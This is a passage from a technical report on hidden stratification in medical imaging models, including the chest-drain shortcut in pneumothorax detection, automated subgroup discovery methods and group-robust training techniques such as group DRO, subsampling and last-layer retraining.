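The model did worst on degenerative disease, even though it was the most common type. The disease is often subtle, and many joints that had it were labeled normal in the training data. Metal hardware was rare but easy to detect because it looks nothing like bone. Rarity alone therefore doesn't reliably predict where a model will fail. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the MURA result matters much to patients, because degenerative disease is seldom urgent or unexpected. They suspect that radiologists often leave such findings out of their reports, which would make labels taken from those reports least accurate for the least important diseases.

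Schema completion works only for subgroups that someone has thought of, and the list can become unmanageable. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon mention a well-known skin-cancer dataset whose more than 2,000 diagnostic categories still left out some important visual subgroups. They propose testing only "subsets of concern", where the model is likely to perform poorly and missed cases would put patients at high risk.

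### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

The best-known case of hidden stratification involves a shortcut learned from ChestX-ray14, a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays labeled for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on this dataset and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this method error auditing.

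They then labelled the drains in the test set. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one, against 0.87 overall. When the model predicted a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time with a drain and 60% without one. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces had drains, the weighted average of the two subgroup AUCs would be 0.91, which is higher than the overall 0.87. The comparison images for the subgroups may have differed, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

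A simple calculation shows how the average hides the problem. Take 1,000 patients with a pneumothorax, with the same 80:20 split, and suppose the model finds 95% of the drained cases and 60% of the undrained ones. (Those two sensitivities are invented.)

| | With drain | Without drain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Found | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Missed | 40 | 80 | 120 |
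| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% | 88% |

The overall sensitivity of 88% includes patients with drains, who have already been diagnosed because a doctor puts in a drain as treatment. For patients who still need a diagnosis, sensitivity is 60%. If an emergency department used the same model on patients who had just arrived, almost none would have a drain, and sensitivity would fall to about 60%.

The same table shows why auditing the errors worked. Undrained cases are a fifth of the patients but two-thirds of the misses, so a radiologist who read 30 misses would expect about 20 of them to have no drain. An audit is much weaker when a subgroup accounts for few of the errors. If the subgroup makes up 5% of the misses, a sample of 30 has only a 19% chance of containing three or more of its cases, and three is hardly enough to notice a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon acknowledge that audits catch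 only fairly large effects.

Drains are common in other pneumothorax data too. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* cites an earlier model with an AUC of 0.92 whose pneumothorax images had drains in about half of cases. The newer study excluded all images with drains and reported AUCs above 0.94, so a detector can evidently do well without this shortcut, at least on that study's images.

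### A commercial model without the gap

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, looked for the same failure in a commercial chest X-ray model. Three specialist radiologists labelled 2,557 X-ray studies from Australia and the United States. The researchers compared the model's AUC for detecting pneumothorax between patients with and without drains, broken bones and air under the skin, and between patients X-rayed upright and in other positions. They decided beforehand to treat a difference of more than 0.05 as clinically significant. The model's AUC in every subgroup was non-inferior to its overall AUC, which was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous form.

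People with ties to the maker appear to have run the pneumothorax study. Harrison.ai, which used to market its radiology products as Annalise.ai, presents the study on its website as evidence. Eight of the eleven authors also wrote *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023), where Annalise.ai is the first affiliation listed. But Oakden-Rayner, who had helped to expose the problem, was also a co-author of the study.

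The margin of 0.05 is also wide for such an accurate model. An AUC of 0.981 means that the model scores a patient without a pneumothorax above one with it 1.9% of the time. A fall of 0.05 would more than triple that rate, to 6.9%. Equal AUCs also don't guarantee equal sensitivity at the operating threshold, as the mammography products showed.

Still, the result is good evidence that the large gap in the ChestX-ray14 model is avoidable. Finer labels may be one reason. ChestX-ray14 has no label for a drain, so a network trained on it can learn the drain as part of the appearance of a collapsed lung. A model that must also report tubes and fractures as separate findings has to learn to distinguish them from the lung. But it could still use a drain as a clue to pneumothorax, and better pneumothorax labels or a wider range of training images might explain the result equally well. Seah and colleagues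 compared subgroups within one finished model, so they could not separate these explanations.

Labels can also show where the disease is in an image. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes an algorithm trained on outlines of the lung's displaced lining as well as yes-or-no labels. The outlines make the network more likely to use the edge of the lung instead of a tube elsewhere in the chest.

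### How software searches for subgroups

Schema completion and error auditing both take a lot of a specialist's time, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a third method, clustering. They used the standard k-means algorithm to divide the test images in a class into two to five clusters, based on the network's internal features. They then looked for a pair of clusters with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster. Clustering came close to reproducing the radiologist's discovery without any drain labels. It failed on MURA, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of images in one cluster and 26% in the other, so nobody would have noticed hardware as the difference.

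GEORGE, introduced by Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, turns this idea into a fuller procedure:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labels that exist.
2. Take the features from just before the model's final output, and compress them to fewer dimensions.
3. Cluster each class separately. The software picks the number of clusters by checking how much closer each image is to its own cluster than to the next one.
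4. Split the clusters further to find small groups that the first pass missed, and discard splits that look spurious.
5. Measure performance on each cluster.

Developers can then use the clusters as groups in group-robust training. Sohoni and colleagues argue for searching the model's own features. If two subgroups of a class had identical features, the model would treat them identically, so a gap in accuracy means that their features differ. A clustering algorithm may still miss the difference.

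Domino, from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, uses features from a separate model that has learned to match images with text, such as CLIP. These features are called embeddings, and an image of a chest drain should have an embedding close to that of the words "chest drain". Domino then looks for slices, its name for subgroups, by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ|Sⱼ) P(yᵢ|Sⱼ)^γ P(ŷᵢ|Sⱼ)^γ,

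where Sⱼ is a slice, zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the prediction of the model under test. A good slice by this formula contains images that resemble each other and share the same label and prediction, for instance similar-looking missed pneumothoraces. The setting γ controls the balance. If it is too low, the images look alike but the errors are mixed, and if it is too high, the errors match but the images may have nothing visible in common. Finally, Domino compares the average embedding of each slice with a long list of phrases and returns the closest phrase as a description.

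Newer methods use language in other parts of the search. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) adds embeddings of radiology reports and scan metadata to Domino, then lists the words that appear more often in a failing slice than among correctly classified images of the same class. For a pneumothorax model deliberately trained with a shortcut involving medical devices, the words included "tube" and "line".

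*GH-ESD* (2025) reverses the order. A language model first proposes kinds of scene in which a detector might fail, a vision-language model finds matching objects, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common among them. It is designed for object detection and segmentation, where a failure may depend on how objects relate to each other, such as a cyclist half hidden by a van. *CB-SLICE* (2026) works with models that first predict human-readable concepts, such as "dark skin", and then derive the label from them. It traces errors back to these concepts, so the explanation comes from the model under test rather than from a second model that may have its own biases. However, a hospital can't apply it to the usual kind of product, which predicts labels directly.

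### How often the searches find real subgroups

To count how often a method succeeds, researchers need to test it on models whose weak subgroups they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests of this kind from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each test, the weak subgroup was rare, badly labelled or affected by a shortcut. Domino identified 36% of these subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase named the subgroup correctly in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on the cause of the weakness. Its clustering was least useful on the shortcut tests, where it did worse than sorting images by true label and prediction. For the pneumothorax model, that sorting would mean looking through the cases it missed. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give developers a false sense of security.

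*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) compared Domino with three other methods. One of them, PlaneSpot, was the researchers' own, so they had an interest in how it ranked. They created blind spots by training models on images with deliberately wrong labels. A blind spot counted as found only if a method covered at least 80% of it in simple computer-generated images, or 50% in real photographs.

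| Method | Blind spots found, generated images | False discoveries, generated images | Blind spots found, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Every method found far fewer blind spots in real photographs than in generated images, despite the easier standard. All of them also did worse when a model had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one. Real failures may be even harder to find, since the models in the generated-image tests got almost every image in a blind spot wrong, and a medical model that misses 40% of a subgroup produces a weaker signal.

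The low false discovery rates, 2% to 9%, come only from the generated images, so they are not a reliable guide to how many false alarms a search through hospital data would produce. The researchers couldn't calculate a rate for real photographs, because a cluster that matches none of the planted blind spots might be a false alarm or a real weakness that nobody planted. The rates also exclude tests in which a method found nothing.

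In Liu and colleagues' results, how well the method found a weak subgroup depended on why the model failed on it. They measured what share of the top ten images in a slice belonged to the weak subgroup. For the device shortcut, the share was 57% using images alone and 64% using images and metadata. The baseline without clustering, the subgroup's share of all misclassified images, was 47%. For rare side-view X-rays, metadata alone reached 91%, but this test was easy because the metadata recorded the view. When the subgroup had noisy labels, images alone gave 67%, no better than the baseline without clustering. The weak subgroup made up 20% of every test set, a much larger share than many dangerous subgroups have in practice.

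A cluster that captures a real subgroup can still understate how badly the model does on it if the cluster also includes other patients. Suppose half the patients in a cluster have undrained pneumothoraces, which the model finds 60% of the time, and half have drained ones, which it finds 95% of the time. The cluster's sensitivity is 77.5%, much less alarming than 60%. Sohoni and colleagues' results have this problem. The table gives the level that GEORGE's best-matching cluster reached in all or most of its runs.

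| Weak subgroup | Share of the cluster in the subgroup | Share of the subgroup in the cluster | Runs reaching both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 77% | 92% | 70% |
| Water birds photographed on land | 19% | 91% | 100% |
| Blond men in face photographs | 14% | 88% | 100% |
| Blond men, using features from a larger pretrained model | 93% | 68% | 100% |

The ordinary model was 40.3% accurate on blond men, but the estimate from the worst cluster was 56.7%. Both figures are far below its overall accuracy of 95.7%, so someone using the search would have found that the model did much worse on some subgroup.

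About half of the benign images in the skin-lesion data contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to recognise. The AUC was 0.957 overall, but 0.922 with only the benign images that had no patch, and 0.875 with only those of lesions that had needed a biopsy. GEORGE separated out the biopsied lesions in 70% of its runs, without labels identifying them as a group.

### From a cluster to a correct description

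A cluster of images becomes a finding only when someone says what the images have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this step with 15 people and 40 slices from an object-detection model. The participants looked at each slice and described a group on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected new images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them.

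Participants were right more often with slices from Domino or PlaneSpot than with random samples of errors. But different people often described the same slice differently, and the number of images that matched a description did not predict whether it was correct. Even if most of the missed stop signs in a slice stand in snow, the model may detect most snowy stop signs. The software chose the slice's images partly for their errors, so they don't show how often the model fails in snow.

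In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) removed the true labels from Domino's formula, so that a hospital could sort new patients into subgroups before anyone had confirmed their diagnoses. In a skin-lesion dataset, the method found a subgroup of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was 5% accurate. The model got about 700 of these 738 lesions wrong, and at least 680 or so of the errors must have been benign lesions that it called malignant.

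The subgroup may be real, but its low accuracy is weak evidence of that. The method sorts images partly by the model's predictions, and the researchers had given those predictions a high weight. Malignant lesions were very rare in the data, so almost any group of lesions that a model labels malignant will consist mostly of false alarms, even if the lesions have nothing else in common.

The follow-up, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), applied the method to a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They fitted 15 subgroups on one set of images and measured the model's accuracy in each subgroup on a separate set of 22,281. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, a wider spread than across subgroups defined by the patients' records. After correction for the number of comparisons, 11 of the 15 subgroups differed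 significantly in accuracy from the remaining images.

The worst subgroup has the same weakness as the skin lesions. The model's sensitivity on it was 98% and its specificity 2%, so it called nearly every image positive. Its accuracy of 61% is roughly the share of those positive calls that were correct. A hospital could use the subgroup to send such cases to a specialist, as the researchers suggest, but it doesn't identify a type of patient.

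Another subgroup, which had the second-lowest accuracy at 76%, is more informative. When the researchers looked through its images, they kept finding pacemakers. Existing pacemaker labels supported this observation, though they covered only 200 test images. A model could plausibly use pacemakers as a shortcut for predicting an enlarged heart, because people who need them often have heart disease.

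A third subgroup contained unusually many men with a high body-mass index, and the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts in it, against 47% in the whole test set. Bissoto and colleagues propose flagging such patients for manual assessment, but they didn't report the model's sensitivity for all heavy men. Its sensitivity was 48% for men overall and 47% for morbidly obese patients, so sex and body size may not have caused the misses. The obvious next step is to measure sensitivity for every heavy man in the test set, for the same reason that Johnson and colleagues tested descriptions on new images. Some of the other subgroups had no clear explanation in the available records.

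### Age, sex, race and skin tone

Developers can measure a model's performance on some subgroups without having to search for them, because patient records or annotators supply the attribute that defines the group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in 2021 that chest X-ray models were more likely to wrongly clear patients from under-served groups, including women, Black patients and people on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people with low incomes. Daneshjou and colleagues found in 2022 that several dermatology models did worse on dark skin than on light skin. In driving, Li and colleagues found in 2023 that pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults.

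The 2026 study of enlarged hearts gives more recent figures for chest X-rays. All of them use the same threshold.

| Patients | Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13,134 | 48% | 94% | 0.86 |
| Women | 9,127 | 46% | 93% | 0.85 |
| Up to 60 years old | 10,032 | 51% | 95% | 0.88 |
| Over 60 | 12,229 | 45% | 92% | 0.83 |
| White | 12,635 | 43% | 94% | 0.85 |
| Black | 1,164 | 60% | 89% | 0.86 |
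| Asian | 2,418 | 48% | 93% | 0.86 |

The model did about equally well for men and women. It was worse for older patients on every measure, so a different threshold would not remove that gap. It found a larger share of the enlarged hearts in Black patients than in white patients, but also had a higher false-alarm rate for them (11% against 6%). The AUCs for the two groups were nearly equal, so the model ranked patients about equally well in each but gave Black patients higher scores relative to the threshold, much as the breast-screening product did for one make of machine.

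This is the opposite of underdiagnosis, but it doesn't refute the 2021 result. The newer study tested one model on one disease, whereas the older one tested whether models wrongly reported no disease at all. The direction of a gap can differ between diseases, so a developer has to measure it for each product. Both kinds of study depend on the original labels. If doctors overlooked a disease more often in one group, the patients they missed would be labeled healthy, and a model that repeated the mistake would look accurate.

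A model's performance can differ between groups even when the attribute that defines them isn't the cause. Bissoto and colleagues cite research in which apparent differences between the sexes on chest X-rays came largely from tubes and other support devices. Similarly, in driving, a detector may miss children because they fill fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, or because its training data contained too few of them. Comparing children with adults who stand farther away and appear the same height would help to separate the two causes. Adding pictures of children is the obvious remedy for too little training data, while a sharper camera might do more if the problem is size.

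Buyers often can't make even these basic comparisons. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 4% of devices came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age.

### An audit that a team could follow

Each method finds failures that the others miss, so an audit should combine them. It makes sense to start with the named subgroups because they need the least interpretation.

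1. Before looking at any results, ask clinicians or road-safety specialists which errors would do the most harm. From their list, pick the subgroups that are also rare, subtle, badly labelled or likely to lack a shortcut. A pneumothorax team would include patients without drains, and a driving team would include children and partly hidden pedestrians.

2. Label those subgroups in the test set and keep the metadata that identifies them. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking out such subsets within the test data so that developers can evaluate each one independently. If a subgroup has too few cases for a useful result, collect more of that subgroup, since another ten thousand random images would add few.

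3. Measure each subgroup at the fixed operating threshold, and report it as a test condition of its own. Check important combinations too, such as undrained patients lying down.

4. Have a specialist read a sample of the misses and a sample of the false alarms, next to correctly classified cases with the same true label. Without the correct cases, the specialist can't tell whether a feature is typical of the errors or of the whole class.

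5. Run an automatic search on one part of the data and measure the subgroups it finds on another part. Repeat it with different random seeds and at least two kinds of features, including the model's own. Treat any cluster that mainly reflects the model's predictions with suspicion.

6. Ask two people to describe each bad cluster separately. Then collect new cases that fit each description, without looking at the model's output, and measure performance on them. Drop the description if the gap disappears.

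7. For each confirmed failure, decide whether to retrain the model, change the threshold, send those cases to a person or exclude them from its intended use. Add the subgroup to the list in step 1, and repeat the whole audit for every new version of the model.

A fleet operator can apply the same steps to recorded drives. The named subgroups should include scenes such as stopped school buses and coned-off lanes, where Waymo's cars failed repeatedly despite a good average crash rate. If an audit finds nothing, the report should list the subgroups the team tested and the number of cases in each, because an automatic search may have missed most of the others.

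## How group-robust training works

Once an audit has confirmed that a model does badly on some group, developers can retrain the model so that the group counts for more. Under ERM, a group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose the training data fall into m groups, with n_g of the n cases in group g. Let θ stand for the network's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and L_g(θ) for the average loss on group g. The two objectives are then:

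ERM: min_θ Σ_g (n_g/n) L_g(θ)

Group DRO: min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

Standard training minimizes the average loss over all cases, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Group-robust training instead minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest average loss, regardless of its size.

It is hard to train on a maximum directly, because the worst group may change after any step. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used an equivalent form:

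min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(θ),

where the weights q_g are at least zero and add up to 1. The forms are equivalent because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. Each set of weights also describes a population in which group g has the share q_g. A model with a low value on this objective therefore has a low training loss for every possible mix of the groups, which is why group DRO suits subpopulation shift.

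### The algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues start with equal weights and repeat four steps:

1. Pick one of the m groups at random, with equal probability, and draw a training case from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that case, and multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on that case, in proportion to the group's new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ. Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η_θ is a second step size.

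The researchers process one batch of cases at a time. They change the group weights gradually, which they found more stable than an earlier algorithm that picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration. A pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than with ordinary training.

They also proved that if the loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley, the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the proof doesn't cover the models in this report. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (Khan and Xu, 2026) gives guarantees for a wider class of minimax problems, under different assumptions.

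### A worked update

Take two groups, A and B, with weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With a step size of 0.5, the multipliers are e^0.1 = 1.105 for A and e^0.5 = 1.649 for B. The weights become 0.553 and 0.824, and dividing by their sum gives 0.40 and 0.60. (The algorithm updates one group at a time, but updating A and then B gives the same result if the losses stay fixed.)

If the losses never changed, B would have 98% of the weight after ten rounds. But the network responds to the weights, so the losses do change. To see what happens, suppose the model has a single parameter θ, and

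L_A = 0.2 + θ² and L_B = (1 − θ)².

At θ = 0, the losses are 0.2 and 1.0, as above. Raising θ towards 1 lowers the loss on B and raises the loss on A. For any fixed weights, the weighted loss is lowest at θ = q_B. In this example, the model moves to that value after each update of the weights.

| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
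| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Settled | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The first round raises B's weight too far, so group A then has the higher loss and its weight rises again. The weights stop changing only when the two losses are equal. B started with the higher loss but ends up with the smaller weight, because a weight of 0.40 is enough to bring its loss down to A's.

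Suppose B makes up 10% of the data. ERM weights the groups 0.9 and 0.1 and reaches losses of 0.21 for A and 0.81 for B. Group DRO cuts the worst loss from 0.81 to 0.36, but raises the average over all cases from 0.27 to 0.36. Giving the groups equal weight produces losses of 0.45 for A and 0.25 for B, so equal weights don't necessarily equalise the losses.

### Why a large network can cancel the weights

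In this example, the model can't fit both groups perfectly, so the weights determine which group it fits better. A large network can often fit every training case, so it doesn't have to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on another. The loss is then close to zero in every group, and multiplying it by any weight leaves it close to zero.

Sagawa and colleagues tested ERM and group DRO on two image datasets that have since become standard benchmarks. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images include 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images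 show blond men. With standard settings, both methods fitted nearly every training image in every group but did much worse on new images from the smallest groups.

Weighting the loss has little effect once a network classifies its training cases correctly by large margins, even though the usual classification loss never quite reaches zero. For a case classified correctly by a margin M, the loss is roughly e^(−M). Multiplying it by a weight w gives e^(−(M − ln w)), so the weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln w. Balancing the largest and smallest groups in Waterbirds requires a relative weight of about 62, and ln 62 is about 4.1. If training continues until the margins are in the hundreds, a difference of 4.1 hardly matters. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) cites the exact result for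 linear models. When such a model can separate the training classes perfectly, weighted and unweighted training end at the same classifier, the one with the largest margin.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that classifiers rely on the shortcut because training tends towards the solution that requires the least memorisation. In Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 training images in which the background is misleading, whereas one that relies on the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird is hard to recognise. If that were 10% of the images (an invented figure), it would have to memorise about 480, so training would favour the background. They proved a version of this for linear models. In one setting, a sufficiently large model had a worst-group error of at least two-thirds, which is worse than guessing. For deep networks, the explanation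 is a hypothesis that fits their experiments.

### Regularisation and the original results

Regularisation is any restriction that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tried two kinds. An ℓ2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, and they made this penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual. Early stopping ends training before the network fits all the training data, here after one epoch (one pass through the data). The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images.

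| Training settings | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Best after wider tuning | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. It helped on Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracy was still 20 points below the average. Strong regularisation made ERM worse, because a network that can't fit all the training data gets the best average by sacrificing accuracy on the smallest group. For group DRO, the same restriction restored the trade-off between groups that allows its weights to have an effect. After tuning, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds (97.0% to 93.5%) and 2.0 points on CelebA (94.9% to 92.9%).

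Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The researchers therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training continues to focus on the small group after its raw loss has fallen to the level of the others. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

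The groups don't have to be exactly right. In another CelebA test, the researchers replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. This is encouraging for a hospital that records, say, a patient's ward but not whether they had a drain, provided the two are closely related.

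These results are from 2019, and later work with better tuning greatly reduced group DRO's lead. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested every method with 50 random combinations of settings, including the learning rate and batch size. ERM then reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Much of the 2019 gap therefore probably came from how ERM was tuned.

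### Reweighting and balanced subsampling

Reweighting gives each group a weight, usually in inverse proportion to its size, and keeps it fixed however well the network performs. A developer can multiply the losses by these weights or draw examples from each group equally often. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, some fixed set of weights leads to the group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem itself. In the worked example they are 0.6 and 0.4, whereas balancing would use 0.5 and 0.5. For losses that aren't convex, such weights may not exist.

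Balanced subsampling discards cases at random until every group is as small as the smallest. This leaves 224 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 in CelebA, less than 5% of the original data in each case. It also changes how much the network has to memorise. Waterbirds now has 56 images from each group, and the background is misleading in 112 of the 224. A network that relies on the background has to memorise those 112. If we again assume, for illustration, that one bird in ten is hard to recognise, a network that relies on the bird has to memorise only about 22. Relying on the background now takes more memorising, even in a network large enough to fit every image.

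Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on CelebA with networks of different sizes. With reweighting, worst-group error rose from 25.6% in the smallest network to more than 60% in the largest. With subsampling, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives some theoretical support by proving that balancing helps a type of linear classifier when the data contain many extreme values.

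Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods directly. The first two columns of results are worst-group accuracies, and the last two are averages over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Points lost without group labels for model selection | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 15.6 | 39 |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 19.7 | 74 |
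| Class reweighting | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 13.1 | 39 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 17.2 | 33 |
| Balanced subsampling | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 10.4 | 5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 14.9 | 39 |

The three methods that use group labels in training are hard to distinguish on these two datasets, because repeated runs of the same method differed by one to three points. Group DRO did clearly better on one of the text datasets, at 78.0% against 69.6% for the next best method. The shortcut in that dataset was to treat negation words as a sign that two sentences contradict each other, and it applied to only a small part of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic for such a mild shortcut.

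Subsampling was also the least dependent on regularisation. With weak regularisation, it lost 1.5 points on average, compared with 12 for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO. It takes less time per epoch, but its overall speed advantage is less certain because it can need more epochs. On Waterbirds, the best subsampled model took about 175 epochs and the best group DRO model about six, so the subsampled model processed more images in total. On CelebA, the subsampled model needed fewer epochs as well as fewer images per epoch.

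The fifth column may matter most to anyone trying to fix a model. It covers model selection, which means choosing the settings and when to stop training, using a validation set separate from the training and test data. Every method lost at least ten points when the researchers selected models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. Labelling the groups in a validation set is therefore worth more than labelling them in the much larger training set.

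That validation set needs enough cases from the smallest group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues could balance theirs because they created the images themselves. If they had used the training proportions, a validation set of 1,200 images would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single image would have changed that group's measured accuracy by seven points.

### Retraining only the last layer

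Deep feature reweighting (DFR) leaves most of a finished network alone. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the right features too, but gives them too little weight in this sum. Their method has three steps:

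1. Train the network with ERM, or take one that already exists.
2. Run it on a small held-out set that contains equal numbers from each group, and record the features.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to those features by logistic regression.

Because the held-out set is balanced, the shortcut no longer predicts the label, and the regression shifts weight to features that do.

They tested whether ERM models had learned the features of the birds themselves by using images of birds on a plain grey background. A model trained on data like the original Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A model whose training set had no birds on the "wrong" background scored 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on the grey ones. A model trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5% on the grey images, so the background shortcut had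 done little to stop the other networks from learning bird features. But all these networks had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and may have learned to recognise birds there.

The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on pairs of small pictures, one above the other. The upper picture served as a simple shortcut, and the lower one showed the object being classified. A new last layer recovered nearly all of the achievable accuracy when the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images. It did not recover that accuracy when the shortcut always matched and the lower picture was as complex as a photograph of a car or truck. For a pneumothorax model, DFR can therefore be expected to work only if the network learned to detect the edge of the collapsed lung as well as the drain.

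The useful features can also disappear before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) left the network unchanged but fitted the new classifier to selected features from all layers. They report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

DFR needs group labels only for the held-out set, which must provide cases for both fitting and tuning the new layer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the training data worked significantly worse. This is probably because the network has already memorised the exceptions in that data, so the features it extracts from them look more reliable than they would for new patients. Retraining the layer takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

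### Training without group labels

In Just Train Twice (JTT), as Idrissi and colleagues describe it, the developer trains a network for only a few epochs and collects the training cases it gets wrong. If the network has mostly learned the shortcut, these should mostly be cases where the shortcut fails. The developer then copies each of them several times and trains a second network on the enlarged dataset.

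In the earlier example of 1,000 pneumothoraces, the model missed 40 of the 800 cases with a drain and 80 of the 200 without one. Suppose the first network makes the same mistakes on its training images, and each missed case appears 20 times in the second training set. That set then contains 1,560 images with drains and 1,720 without, so the share of undrained cases rises from 20% to 52% without anyone having to label drains. However, the first network also gets mislabelled images wrong, and the method copies those too, which is a concern for datasets whose labels come from software that reads reports.

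JTT still needs group labels in the validation set to decide how long to train the first network and how many copies to make of the examples that network misclassifies. Without those labels, its accuracy fell more than that of any other method in the table. Even with them, its average over the four datasets was 74.1%, barely above the 73.5% for ERM and below the 76.2% for balancing the classes. Class balancing is therefore the better method to try first when the training data has no group labels.

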